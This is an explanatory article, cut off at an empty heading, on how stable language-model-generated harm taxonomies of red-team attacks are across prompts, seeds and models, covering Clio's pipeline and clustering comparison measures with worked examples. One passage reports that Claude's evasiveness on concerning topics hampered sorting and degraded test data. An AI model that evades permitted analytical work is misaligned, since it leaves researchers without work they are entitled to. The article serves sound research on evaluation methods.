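# Stability of model-generated harm categories across prompts, seeds and models

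## How language models turn red-team attacks into harm categories

A red-team attack is an attempt, by a person or a program, to make an AI system produce harmful output. Developers and researchers collect large numbers of these attacks as text and use language models to sort them into harm categories. A harm category is a named class of harms or attacks, such as "financial fraud" or "instructions for making weapons", with a definition and a set of members. A whole set of these categories is a taxonomy. Treating such a taxonomy as a finding about the risks of AI systems assumes that sorting the same attacks again would produce the same harms. One complete pass from texts to named categories is a run, and stability is the degree to which repeated runs give the same categories after a change in something that should not matter. Stability does not guarantee validity, the degree to which the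 categories correspond to the harms they stand for, because every run could repeat the same errors.

Language models sort red-team attacks into categories because the collections are now too large for people to read. The Anthropic Red Team dataset, written by crowdworkers, already held tens of thousands of dialogues in 2022, and later collections are larger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 AI models with instructions hidden in material such as emails, web pages and code. A similar challenge, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), drew 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Reading the distinct prompts alone, at one minute each, would take one person almost 3,500 hours.

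Someone also has to decide which attacks to include. Only 8,648 of the 272,000 attempts in the competition succeeded, so an analyst who excludes failed attacks sorts about 3% of the attempts. Removing repeated prompts from the *LLMail-Inject* collection shrinks it by more than half.

### From a pile of texts to named categories

Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude, is a good worked example because most of its settings are public. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (December 2024). It analyzes conversations with Claude, most of them harmless, though Anthropic also runs it on conversations that its safety filters have flagged. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), the system is now called Anthropic Insights and still uses the same basic method. The settings below are from 2024.

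Clio starts from a random sample of conversations, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. One method samples individual model replies and keeps the latest reply from each conversation, which gives long conversations more weight. The other samples whole conversations with equal weight.

A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, then answers a question about each conversation in at most two sentences. The standard question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The grouping that follows uses only these answers, so the choice of question determines which features of a conversation affect it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a scene for a novel in which a swindler phones a widow and talks her out of her savings. The standard question would probably produce a summary about fraud. Tamkin and colleagues also mention the question "What is the user's prompting style?", which would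 produce a summary about fictional framing, and the same attack would then be grouped with quite different conversations.

A summary can also cover several of these features at once. *MapExplorer* (2024) took a public collection of human-written red-team dialogues and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to condense each one into at most three sentences on the context, the attacker's technique and how the output could do harm.

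The summaries depend on chance as well as on the choice of question. A language model picks each word at random, favoring likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Clio's summaries use a temperature of 0.2, which is low but not zero, so the same conversation can get a differently worded summary on a second run.

An embedding model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Clio uses all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers per summary. The same model gives essentially the same numbers for a given text every time, but a different model would place some texts closer together and others further apart.

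Clustering is the automatic grouping of items by closeness, without categories given in advance. Its result is a partition, a division of the texts into groups that do not yet have names. Clio mainly uses k-means, an old and fast algorithm for which the analyst fixes the number of groups, k, beforehand. Each group has a centre, which is a point in the same 768-dimensional space as the embeddings, and the algorithm tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

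J = ‖x₁ − m₁‖² + ‖x₂ − m₂‖² + … + ‖xₙ − mₙ‖²

Here n is the number of texts, x₁ is the embedding of the first text, and m₁ is the centre of the group to which that text belongs. J is therefore the total squared distance between the texts and their centres. The algorithm begins with k provisional centres and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign every text to the nearest centre.
2. Move every centre to the average position of the texts now assigned to it.

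It stops when no text changes group. Neither step can increase J, so the procedure always settles, but the result can depend on the starting centres, which the program usually picks at random. The random seed is the number that fixes such random choices. Many implementations use k-means++, a refinement that spreads out the starting centres but still picks them at random. *A Computational Approach to Modeling Conversational Systems* (2025), which groups dialogue utterances in this way, states that k-means++ makes a poor result less likely.

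The analyst chooses k, the number of groups. Tamkin and colleagues adjust it to the size of the dataset and sometimes use many thousands of groups. They do not publish the exact values, because these would reveal how much coordinated abuse could occur without forming its own group. As a result, outsiders cannot repeat a Clio run exactly.

Other clustering algorithms don't need k, the number of groups, to be set in advance. HDBSCAN groups texts that lie densely together and leaves outliers ungrouped; the analyst sets a minimum group size instead. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) applies it to successful machine-composed attacks on the model Llama-3-70B, with a minimum of 15 attacks per group. The attacks from one setting of the attack program formed 14 groups. Those from a more aggressive setting, which succeeded more often, formed 24 finer groups with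 comparable coverage of harms. This suggests that the number of harm categories can rise with the volume of material even when the range of harms stays much the same, but it doesn't test stability, because the two batches contained different attacks.

In ordinary research runs, Clio protects privacy by discarding any group that falls below a minimum number of user accounts and conversations. Anthropic does not apply this threshold in its safety runs, which aim to find and act against people who break its rules. Such a threshold can determine whether a rare harm appears in a harm taxonomy at all.

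A language model, called the labelling model, then names each group. In Clio, this was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from the group and, for contrast, the 50 summaries from other groups that lie closest to the group's centre. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. In a group of 500 conversations, the name is therefore based on a tenth of the members, and another run may draw a different tenth. The temperature at this step is 1, so even identical samples can yield different names. The instructions to the model, which are a separate choice, call for specific wording about harmful topics and include examples of acceptable names.

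Several thousand named groups are still too many to survey, so Clio merges them into higher-level categories. It embeds the groups' names and descriptions and uses k-means again to form neighbourhoods of about 40 groups, because the full list may be too long for the labelling model to process at once. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every group to the best-fitting category, and renames each category according to the groups assigned to it. Clio randomly shuffles the list of categories during assignment so that a category doesn't gain groups merely because it is near the top.

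With L levels, the target number of categories at each level above the base is (top ÷ base)^(1/(L−1)) times the number at the level below, where "top" and "base" are the numbers at the highest and lowest levels. With 1,000 base groups, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is one tenth, which gives 1,000, 100 and 10. The prompt allows between half and one and a half times the target, so a level with a target of 20 harm categories may end up with anywhere from 10 to 30.

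### Letting the model propose the categories

In a second family of methods, a language model reads the texts, or short versions of them, in portions and proposes categories directly, without using this geometry. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) traces the recent history of these methods. In TopicGPT, from 2024, the model compares one text at a time with a growing list of topics and stops early if 200 texts in a row add nothing new. TnT-LLM, from the same year, summarises a sample of the texts, drafts a taxonomy from a first batch of summaries, and revises it with each further batch. In both methods, the order of the texts might also affect the categories, although it should not.

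Löwe and Silcock replace the fixed sequence with a coordinating model that chooses each step. It usually starts with six or seven "proposers". Each reads a random sample of the collection and drafts its own set of categories, following a different instruction about style, such as to split finely or to merge when in doubt. Another model combines the drafts. It keeps categories that only one proposer found but flags them as less certain, which provides a small stability check within a single run. Further models test the combined taxonomy on texts that none of them has read and suggest repairs. Finally, a cheaper model assigns every text to a category or to "none". The user sets a permitted range for the number of categories and can add a description of their purpose.

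Löwe and Silcock justify this flexibility by arguing that clustering has no single right answer. The same academic abstracts could be grouped by topic, method or dataset. Red-team attacks could likewise be grouped by harm, technique, victim or the product under attack. Two runs may therefore produce different categories because they group the attacks by different criteria, even if neither is in error.

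Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) argue more directly against embeddings in *CALLIOPE*. A pipeline like Clio's uses a language model to extract rich descriptions, converts them into lists of numbers, and then reconstructs a readable description of each group from its members. They consider this convoluted and prone to losing information. In their own system, built at Google, a model writes a summary and a few keywords for each document. The system counts the keywords and passes the most frequent ones to a model that proposes topics. The model then assigns each summary to a topic, and the process repeats within each topic. Instead of k, the analyst chooses the number of levels.

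The direct route costs more because a language model has to process every text several times. On a dataset of over a million short requests to digital assistants, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $175, compared with $40 for Urania, a relative of Clio with formal privacy guarantees. They also ran each method ten times for every combination of settings, more than most studies of this kind do. They report the average and spread of quality scores across these runs, but ten taxonomies can score equally well without containing the same topics.

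*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of AI harms from complaints and worries posted on Reddit rather than from red-team attacks. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite filtered 5.7 million posts down to 575,000 about AI harms and summarised each one. It then extracted topics from the summaries and merged them repeatedly until 12 categories with 47 subdivisions remained.

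The researchers partly set the boundary of "harm" when they designed the filter, before the model proposed any categories. They decided, for example, that a post about a hypothetical harm counts only if it clearly expresses distress such as anxiety or dread. They also preferred letting in irrelevant posts to missing real cases, and relied on the later assignment step to remove the surplus. When two of them checked 100 posts by hand, they found that 15 of the 50 the filter had accepted did not concern AI harm, and that it had wrongly rejected one of the other 50.

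### How well Clio sorts, and what Anthropic tested

In one of Anthropic's two checks of Clio, people reviewed the output of each stage. They judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate (93% for randomly chosen conversations and 98% for those that safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful). They also examined 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 groups. The titles fitted 99% of the groups made from random conversations and 96% of those made from flagged ones, and on average about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. When titles for flagged groups failed, they were usually too vague about the type of harm. After groups were merged into broader categories, 97% of the category titles matched their contents.

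These good figures make it unlikely that the categories are simply noise. But a reviewer who asks whether a conversation fits its group is judging a single run. The call to the widow fits equally well under "financial fraud" and "manipulation of vulnerable people", so two runs could produce different categories and both pass the review.

In the second check, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages about 20 topics they had specified, then measured how many Clio assigned to the right topic. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a repeat of the test with 19,488 conversations on 18 concerning topics, including drug manufacture and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures, accuracy fell to 84%.

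The lower number is the relevant one for red-team material. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which hampered the sorting and probably also made the artificial conversations worse. They also attribute it partly to overlap between topics. Fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, for instance, are hard to keep apart. Real harms overlap too, so better test data would not solve this second problem.

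For both percentages, Clio formed its own small groups, but the researchers supplied the 20 or 18 top-level categories in advance, and Clio only had to match its groups to them. The scores therefore don't cover the step that generates top-level categories, which is where a harm taxonomy gets its headings. When Clio did generate its own headings for the same data, the researchers compared them with the known topics by eye and found most of them sensible. Requests for help with academic cheating mostly went into a category about academic cheating, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under a heading that combined explaining complex topics with fixing technology problems.

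Tamkin and colleagues write that conversation types form "a continuous manifold" rather than a set of well-separated clusters, so k-means has to impose boundaries on texts that shade into one another. They note that several groups may describe the same behaviour. They also warn that Clio finds only patterns that appear across many conversations, which makes it unsuitable for detecting rare behaviours, including a single case of extreme misuse, and that a missing pattern does not prove the behaviour is absent. This is a serious limitation for a harm taxonomy because the rarest attack may matter most.

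In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations each, and found during that work that the results were sensitive to the wording of the question asked about each conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) restricts the published accuracy figures to questions about the topic of a conversation, because nobody had validated questions that ask Claude to judge behaviour or emotion. It cautions that names and descriptions tend to overstate harms, partly because the prompts favour clear statements of harmful behaviour. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. About a tenth of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, yet each goes into only one group.

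Anthropic warns in the same guidance that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings, and that differences in group size may reflect randomness in the model's output rather than real differences in how common something is. It advises researchers who want to measure how common a behaviour is to count it with fixed categories, and to use the open-ended groups to learn what those categories contain.

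## When two sets of harm categories count as the same

Two runs on the same attacks can produce harm categories that differ in how they group the attacks, in the name and definition of each group, and in the number and sizes of the groups. Any of these can change while others stay the same.

Category names change most easily. Suppose two runs put the same 300 attacks into one group, but the labelling model names it "harassment" in the first run and "targeted abuse" in the second. The partition hasn't changed, but a reader who compares only the names would think one harm had disappeared and another had been added. It is harder to notice when the name stays the same and the attacks change. Both runs may have a "fraud" category, but the first puts phishing emails and fake investments in it, while the second puts requests for forged documents there and moves the phishing emails to "cybercrime".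 The two fraud categories may even contain the same number of attacks, although most of the attacks are different.

Two runs can also agree on a category's name and members but define it differently. For example, one might define harassment as "repeated unwanted contact" and the other as "any demeaning message". The difference matters only when someone uses the taxonomy to sort new attacks. Its effect can be measured by having a model sort a new batch under each set of definitions and comparing the two partitions. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes a similar method for comparing clusterings of different datasets, in which a classifier trained on each clustering labels the other dataset. She cautions that it isn't clear what bias the classifier introduces. The same concern applies to a language model, because its existing concept of harassment can affect how it applies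 the written definitions.

The number of categories is the weakest evidence of sameness. With k-means it's identical in every run because the analyst fixed it.

### Ten attacks, sorted twice

An invented example shows how the common measures work. The first run sorts ten attacks into weapons (attacks 1–4), fraud (5–7) and harassment (8–10). The second run sorts them into weapons (1–4), "scams and threats" (5–8) and "hate" (9–10). Only attack 8 has changed company, but two of the three names are new. This table counts the attacks that each pair of categories shares:

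| First run | Weapons | Scams and threats | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Harassment | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The minimal matching distance is the easiest measure to read. It pairs the categories of the two runs one to one so that the paired categories share as many attacks as possible, and then gives the share of attacks left over:

matching distance = 1 − (attacks shared by paired categories) ÷ (all attacks) = 1 − (4 + 3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.1

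Chacón (2019), in *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance and the adjusted Rand*, uses another name for this distance and explains it as the smallest share of items one would have to relabel to make the two partitions identical. The pairing ignores the categories' names, so if a second run only swapped the names "fraud" and "harassment", the distance would be 0.

The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of attacks instead of single attacks. Ten attacks form M = 45 pairs. In the first run, A = 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 pairs lie in the same category. In the second run the number is B = 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. The pairs that lie together in both runs number T = 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. If the two runs had nothing to do with each other but kept their category sizes, T would on average be A × B ÷ M = 12 × 13 ÷ 45 = 3.47. The index, in the notation of Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and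 Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, is:

adjusted Rand index = (T − AB/M) ÷ ((A + B)/2 − AB/M) = (10 − 3.47) ÷ (12.5 − 3.47) = 0.72

Identical partitions score 1, chance agreement scores about 0, and worse than chance is negative.

Variation of information, a measure from information theory, is the uncertainty that remains about an attack's category in one run when its category in the other is known, added up over both directions. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two possibilities with probabilities p and q, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − q log₂ q.

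In the example, if an attack belongs to "weapons" or "hate" in the second run, its category in the first run is certain. If it belongs to "scams and threats", the odds are three to one that it was fraud rather than harassment, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Four attacks in ten are in this category, so it contributes 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32 bits. In the other direction, the attacks labeled "harassment" in the first run are split one to two between two second-run categories, which is 0.92 bits of uncertainty. They make up three attacks in ten, so they contribute 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.28 bits. The variation of information is the sum, 0.60 bits, and would be 0 if the partitions were identical.

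### Matching the names

None of these three measures uses the names. Theme churn does little else. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, use it to compare repeated analyses of customer feedback. With K1 categories in one run, K2 in the other and M matched categories (M no longer stands for pairs of attacks):

theme churn = 1 − 2M ÷ (K1 + K2)

If all three names in the ten-attack example match, churn is 1 − 6/6 = 0. If only "weapons" matches, it's 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. So the same two lists can look perfectly stable or mostly unstable, depending on whether "hate" counts as a match for "harassment".

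Bagal and colleagues match categories by comparing embeddings of their names. They compute the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. They discard pairs with a similarity below 0.82. From the remaining pairs, they choose the one-to-one matching with the most matches and, if several tie, the one with the highest total similarity.

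A rule that maximizes the number of matches first, and similarity second, can fail to pair the two most similar names. Suppose "fraud" can match both "online fraud" (similarity 0.95) and "scams" (0.84), while "phishing" can match only "online fraud" (0.83). The rule pairs "fraud" with "scams" and "phishing" with "online fraud", because that makes two matches instead of one.

The threshold has a large effect on measured churn. Bagal and colleagues recalculated theme churn for the same stored answers, which Claude Fable 5 had produced from 100 feedback records. Churn was 0.36 at a threshold of 0.76, 0.55 at 0.82 and 0.81 at 0.90. A churn figure therefore means little without its threshold, and it is better to report churn at a range of thresholds than at one.

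*Decoding Funded Research* (2025), which compares topics from three topic models, also chooses a threshold of 0.82, because lower values grouped unlike topics together and higher ones missed clear overlaps. This agreement doesn't make 0.82 a standard, since the two studies use different embedding models, which can give the same pair of names different similarities. *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies that use language models to find themes in text, identifies this as an obstacle to comparing published results.

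*Auto-TA* (2025) avoids an arbitrary threshold by averaging similarities. For each theme in one set, it takes the similarity to the closest theme in the other set, then averages these values. It repeats the calculation in the opposite direction and averages the two results. The resulting score doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. A score of 0.8 could mean that every harm category reappeared slightly reworded, or that most reappeared word for word and one is missing.

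Bagal and colleagues also compare the sizes of categories whose names match. For each match, they divide the difference between the two counts by the larger count, then average the results. In the ten-attack example, if all three names match, this gives (0 + 1/4 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.19. If only "weapons" matches, the result is 0, a perfect score based on just one of the three categories.

### Chance, and why the scores don't compare

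The adjusted Rand index corrects a simpler measure, the Rand index, which is the share of pairs that both runs group together or both keep apart. In the ten-attack example, the Rand index is 40 of 45 pairs, or 0.89. If one run sorts 100 attacks into 20 categories of five and the other assigns them at random to 20 categories of the same size, the expected Rand index is 0.92, because with many small categories nearly every pair is apart in both runs. These two unrelated taxonomies would score higher than the two in the ten-attack example, which differ over a single attack.

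Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019) argue in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* that an index should have a constant baseline, meaning that a random partition gets the same expected score whatever the number and size of its groups. The adjusted Rand index has this property, but variation of information does not. The maximum variation of information also grows with the number of items, from 3.3 bits for ten attacks to 13.3 bits for 10,000. Dividing by that maximum doesn't make scores from different datasets comparable, according to *A Split-Merge Framework for Comparing Clusterings* (2012).

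The matching distance has a related problem, because its maximum depends on the number of categories. With two categories it can't exceed 0.5, because swapping the pairing would then give a smaller distance. With 20 categories of equal size, two unrelated partitions can reach 0.95. A distance of 0.4 is therefore close to the maximum when there are two categories, but shows a fair amount of agreement when there are 20. Chacón recommends also reporting the distance as a share of its maximum. In the ten-attack example the maximum is 0.6, so a distance of 0.1 is a sixth of the maximum. Von Luxburg notes that average distances between runs tend to rise with the number of clusters even in data without cluster structure, and describes dividing by the score that such data would give.

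Another of Chacón's examples shows why a chance baseline matters for rare harms. If two runs each put 18 of 20 attacks in a large category and 2 in a small one, with no overlap between the small categories, the matching distance is only 0.2. The adjusted Rand index is −0.10, slightly worse than chance, because two random groupings with the same category sizes would agree about as well. If the small category were "biological weapons", it would appear in both runs but contain entirely different attacks.

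The adjusted Rand index also depends on how "chance" is defined. The standard version compares the result with random partitions that have the same number and sizes of categories as the real ones. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, object that this often doesn't fit the clustering method, because k-means, for example, fixes the number of groups but not their sizes. They derive versions for random partitions with a fixed number of groups and for all possible partitions. For the ten attacks, the index is 0.72 with the standard definition, 0.75 with only the number of groups fixed, and 0.63 with all possible partitions. These differences are modest, but Gates and Ahn show that the choice can change which pair of clusterings looks most similar.

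Theme churn has no correction for chance. Language models probably reuse stock headings, so two runs on quite different red-team collections could both list "fraud and scams" and "hate speech". Matching the categories from two unrelated collections would give a rough idea of how low churn can be when no real theme recurs.

So 0.72, 0.1 and 0.60 bits all describe the same pair of partitions, and turning the distances into similarities wouldn't make them comparable. The measures don't even agree on which of two changes is larger. Suppose that in another rerun fraud and harassment stay as they were, but weapons splits into "firearms" (attacks 1–2) and "explosives" (3–4):

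| Measure | Attack 8 moves, two names change | Weapons splits in two |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Rand index (higher is closer) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Matching distance (lower is closer) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Variation of information (lower is closer) | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Theme churn (lower is closer) | 0 to 0.67 | 0.14 to 0.43 |

The split is the smaller change by the adjusted Rand index and variation of information, and the larger one by the matching distance.

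Such conflicts are common in practice. Gösgens and colleagues ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 real datasets and compared pairs of algorithms by how close their results came to a reference partition. The adjusted Rand index and variation of information ranked the two algorithms in opposite orders in almost 40% of cases. The team also tested two algorithms for grouping articles at a news aggregator. One scored higher on the adjusted Rand index and the other on adjusted mutual information (a chance-corrected measure from information theory). In a live trial, users preferred the one with the higher adjusted Rand index. The trial covered only one product, so it doesn't settle which index is better for comparing harm categories.

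Gates shows how a single score can hide differences in how groups change. He compares one partition of 100 items, in groups of 60, 20 and 20, with three others of the same shape. All three comparisons have an adjusted Rand index of 0.342. In the first, one of the groups of 20 is split across all three new groups. In the third, the same group stays intact, while the other small group is absorbed into the large one. Normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to small groups, rises from 0.218 in the first comparison to 0.598 in the third, indicating more agreement. The matching distance, calculated from his tables, rises from 0.31 to 0.40, indicating less agreement. An analyst who cares about one rare harm would want to know whether its group was split or stayed intact, and can't learn this from the adjusted Rand index alone.

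### Splits, nested categories, mixed attacks and leftovers

When a second run splits "weapons" into "firearms" and "explosives", it's debatable whether anything has gone wrong. The second run adds a distinction but doesn't contradict the first. Variation of information can separate this case from a real disagreement, because one of its two halves is 0 whenever one partition refines the other. After the split, every attack in "firearms" or "explosives" was previously in "weapons", so one half is 0 and the other is 0.40 bits. When attack 8 moves, both halves are above 0 (0.32 and 0.28 bits), so neither partition refines the other.

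One-to-one matching handles splits badly, since "weapons" can pair with only one of the two categories that replace it. Chacón gives an example from real data, comparing two automatic groupings of 8,183 cells from a lymphoma patient with an expert's five groups. One method found only three groups, and the other found five but broke one of the expert's groups largely in two. The three groups are closer to the expert's by matching distance (0.091 against 0.127), but the five are slightly closer by the adjusted Rand index (0.90 against 0.89).

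Comparing names has the same difficulty. Yi and colleagues point out that one generated theme may correspond to several human themes and some human themes to none. They still propose one-to-one matching, but add a measure of the share of human themes that have a match above a threshold. *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models* (Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues, 2021) lets a reference topic match several model topics and counts it as covered if it matches at least one. Under that rule, "weapons" still counts as covered after the split, provided the name or contents of at least one part are close enough to it. The rule is useful for checking whether a harm still appears in the taxonomy, but a run that split "weapons" into 30 categories would also satisfy it.

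When categories are nested, one taxonomy may put "phishing" under "fraud" while another puts it at the top level. Comparing only the top levels exaggerates this difference, and comparing only the lowest levels misses it. *On comparing clusterings* (Gates, Wood and colleagues, 2017) instead compares the taxonomies one attack at a time, using a random walk. The walk starts at one attack, moves to a category containing it, then to another attack in that category, and so on, regularly returning to the start. It often visits attacks that share categories with the first one. The method compares the pattern of visits under the two taxonomies, gives each starting attack a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores. A setting determines whether broad or narrow levels count for more.

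For a simple partition, an attack's score is the number of attacks that share its category in both sets, itself included, divided by the size of the larger of its two categories. In the ten-attack example, attacks 1–4 score 1, attacks 5–7 score 0.75, attacks 9 and 10 score 0.67, and attack 8 scores 0.25, for an average of 0.78. The separate scores are more useful than the average here because they show which attack moved.

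The same method also works for attacks that belong to several categories, such as the swindler's call to the widow. The standard adjusted Rand index doesn't, because it requires each attack to have exactly one category. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) extends the usual measures to this case. Such extensions need checking. When Gates and colleagues shuffled the memberships of 1,024 items step by step, a popular extension of normalised mutual information showed no similarity once they had randomised just over half.

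A simpler option is to compare one category at a time with the Jaccard index, which is the number of attacks in both versions of the category divided by the number in at least one. "Fraud" and "scams and threats" share three of their four attacks, which gives 0.75. The index works whether or not categories overlap.

Two runs that disagree can get a perfect agreement score because of leftovers, the attacks that HDBSCAN or a language model puts in no category. Suppose the first run puts attacks 1–4 in weapons and 5–7 in fraud and leaves 8–10 unassigned, while the second puts 1–4 in weapons and 8–10 in harassment and leaves 5–7 unassigned. The runs agree only on weapons. But if the leftovers count as one more category, both partitions are {1–4}, {5–7}, {8–10}, and the adjusted Rand index is 1. If each leftover counts as its own category, the index is 0.58.

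Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, writes that he knows of no agreement measure that treats outliers properly. Analysts either ignore them or count them as an ordinary group. He argues that a proper measure would let ordinary categories match in any way but require the outliers of one run to match those of the other. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025), which covers the related task of scoring a single partition's quality, recommends calculating the score without the outliers and then multiplying it by the share of items that have a group. The four attacks with a category in both runs here agree perfectly, but the multiplication lowers the score to 0.4. *Iterative Subsampling in Solution Path Clustering of Noisy Big Data* (2014) uses two adjusted Rand indices, one for the items in groups and one for the recognition of noise. The second index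 deserves attention for red-team attacks because unusual attacks are likely to be classed as noise.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many attacks would land in a different category after a rerun? | Matching distance, with its maximum |
| Do the groupings agree better than chance? | Adjusted Rand index or adjusted mutual information |
| Does one run merely divide the harms more finely? | The two halves of variation of information |
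| Would a reader see the same list of harms? | Theme churn at several thresholds |
| Did one particular harm category come back? | Jaccard index of its members |
| Which attacks keep changing company? | Scores for single attacks |
| Are the harms equally common in both runs? | Difference in counts, with the share of categories matched |

For the second question, *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index when the reference partition has large groups of equal size, and adjusted mutual information when the sizes are uneven and some groups are small. The adjusted Rand index counts pairs, which gives big groups more weight. Misplacing one attack breaks 499 pairs in a category of 500 but four in a category of five. By the paper's advice, adjusted mutual information suits a harm taxonomy with a few common harms and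 many rare ones. Gösgens and colleagues would replace the adjusted Rand index with the ordinary correlation between the two runs' lists of pairs, because the correlation has better mathematical properties. The correlation for the ten attacks is also 0.72.

With more than two runs, researchers usually average over all pairs of runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so these are not 45 independent observations. Bagal and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty in one of their experiments by leaving out a whole run at a time. An average can also hide a split among the runs. If five runs sort by harm and five by technique, agreement is high within each group and low between the groups, but the mean shows neither, so the full table of pairwise scores is worth printing.

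A claim that a harm taxonomy is stable needs at least one measure of whether the categories contain the same attacks and one of whether they have the same names. Two runs can both produce a category called "fraud" but put different attacks in it. They can also group the attacks identically but name the groups differently, which leaves readers of the two reports with different lists of dangers.

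## What changes when only the random seed changes

Rerunning a pipeline on the same attacks, with the same prompts and models but a different random seed, shows how much of a taxonomy is due to chance. The results of published reruns of this kind range from almost perfect reported agreement to lists that share hardly any themes. These studies used customer feedback, an interview, the written reasoning of language models, and engineering hazards, but no red-team attacks.

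### Where chance enters a run

The groups that k-means produces depend on where its centres start. Suppose an analyst wants to split four attacks into two groups, and their embeddings are (0,0), (0,1), (3,0) and (3,1). The first number reflects the harm (0 for fraud, 3 for weapons), and the second reflects the technique (0 for a plain request, 1 for a fictional story).

If the centres start at (0,0) and (3,0), the two fraud attacks join one centre and the two weapons attacks join the other. The centres then move to (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), and no attack changes group after that. Every attack is 0.5 from its centre, so the total squared distance J is 4 × 0.5² = 1.

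If the centres start at (0,0) and (0,1) instead, the weapons attack at (3,0) is slightly closer to the lower centre and the one at (3,1) to the upper centre. The groups are now plain requests and fictional stories, with centres at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), and J is 4 × 1.5² = 9. Every attack is still closer to its own centre than to the other, so the algorithm stops at this local optimum, although a much better solution exists.

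No two attacks share a group in both results, so the number of pairs that lie together in both runs is T = 0. Each run has two pairs that lie together (A = B = 2), out of M = 6 pairs in all:

adjusted Rand index = (0 − 4/6) ÷ (2 − 4/6) = −0.5

This is well below chance. With one seed the analyst would report two harms, and with another, two techniques.

If the program picks two of the four attacks at random as starting centres, it gets stuck in two of the six possible cases. K-means++ makes this less likely by picking the second centre with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the first. From (0,0), the squared distances are 1, 9 and 10, so the chance of a bad choice is 1 in 20. Analysts also run k-means several times and keep the result with the lowest J. Even without k-means++, the chance that five starts all get stuck is 1 in 243.

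Restarts help only if one solution has a clearly lower J. If the two weapons attacks were at 1 instead of 3, sorting by harm and sorting by technique would both give J = 1, so the score would not favor either. Near-ties are likely in real collections, since Tamkin and colleagues found that types of conversation blend into one another.

A few restarts may also not be enough to find the best solution. Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2026), in *A K-Means, Ward, and DBSCAN Repeatability Study*, ran three k-means programs on 60,000 artificial points in ten known groups, each with k-means++ and five starts. One program came close to the best solution, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.88 against the true groups. The other two stopped at a local optimum and scored 0.78. Some algorithms, such as Ward's method, avoid random starts. Ward's method begins with every item as its own group and repeatedly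 merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups.

Many pipelines also reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions before clustering, often with a program called UMAP. UMAP uses randomness to save time and to solve a hard optimization problem. According to its documentation, the results are relatively stable but can differ between runs. Setting a seed makes a result exactly reproducible, but running the program on several processor threads reintroduces some variation. HDBSCAN has no random starting centres, but it can still form different groups after this step because the positions of its input points differ between runs. For standard topic-modelling programs, *TriTopic* (2026) reports that two runs often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72.

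Chance also affects which summaries the labelling model sees. Suppose a harassment group has 500 attacks, of which ten threaten violence against judges. A random sample of 50, the number Clio uses, will miss all ten about 35% of the time, so the threats may appear in the group's description in one run and not in the next. The risk is greater if the model never sees most of the collection. *TaxCE* (2026), which compares several ways of building taxonomies, includes a baseline in which the model drafts all three levels from one random sample of documents. A harm missing from that sample can get a category only if the model supplies one from general knowledge.

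The labelling model also draws its words at random. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a category name can begin with "fraud" (0.6) or "scams" (0.4). At temperature 1, two runs choose the same word with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. At temperature 0.2, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the two runs agree 79% of the time. An early word also affects later ones. For example, a model that proposes categories directly may not add a separate "phishing" category if its list starts with "online crime".

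### Variation at temperature zero

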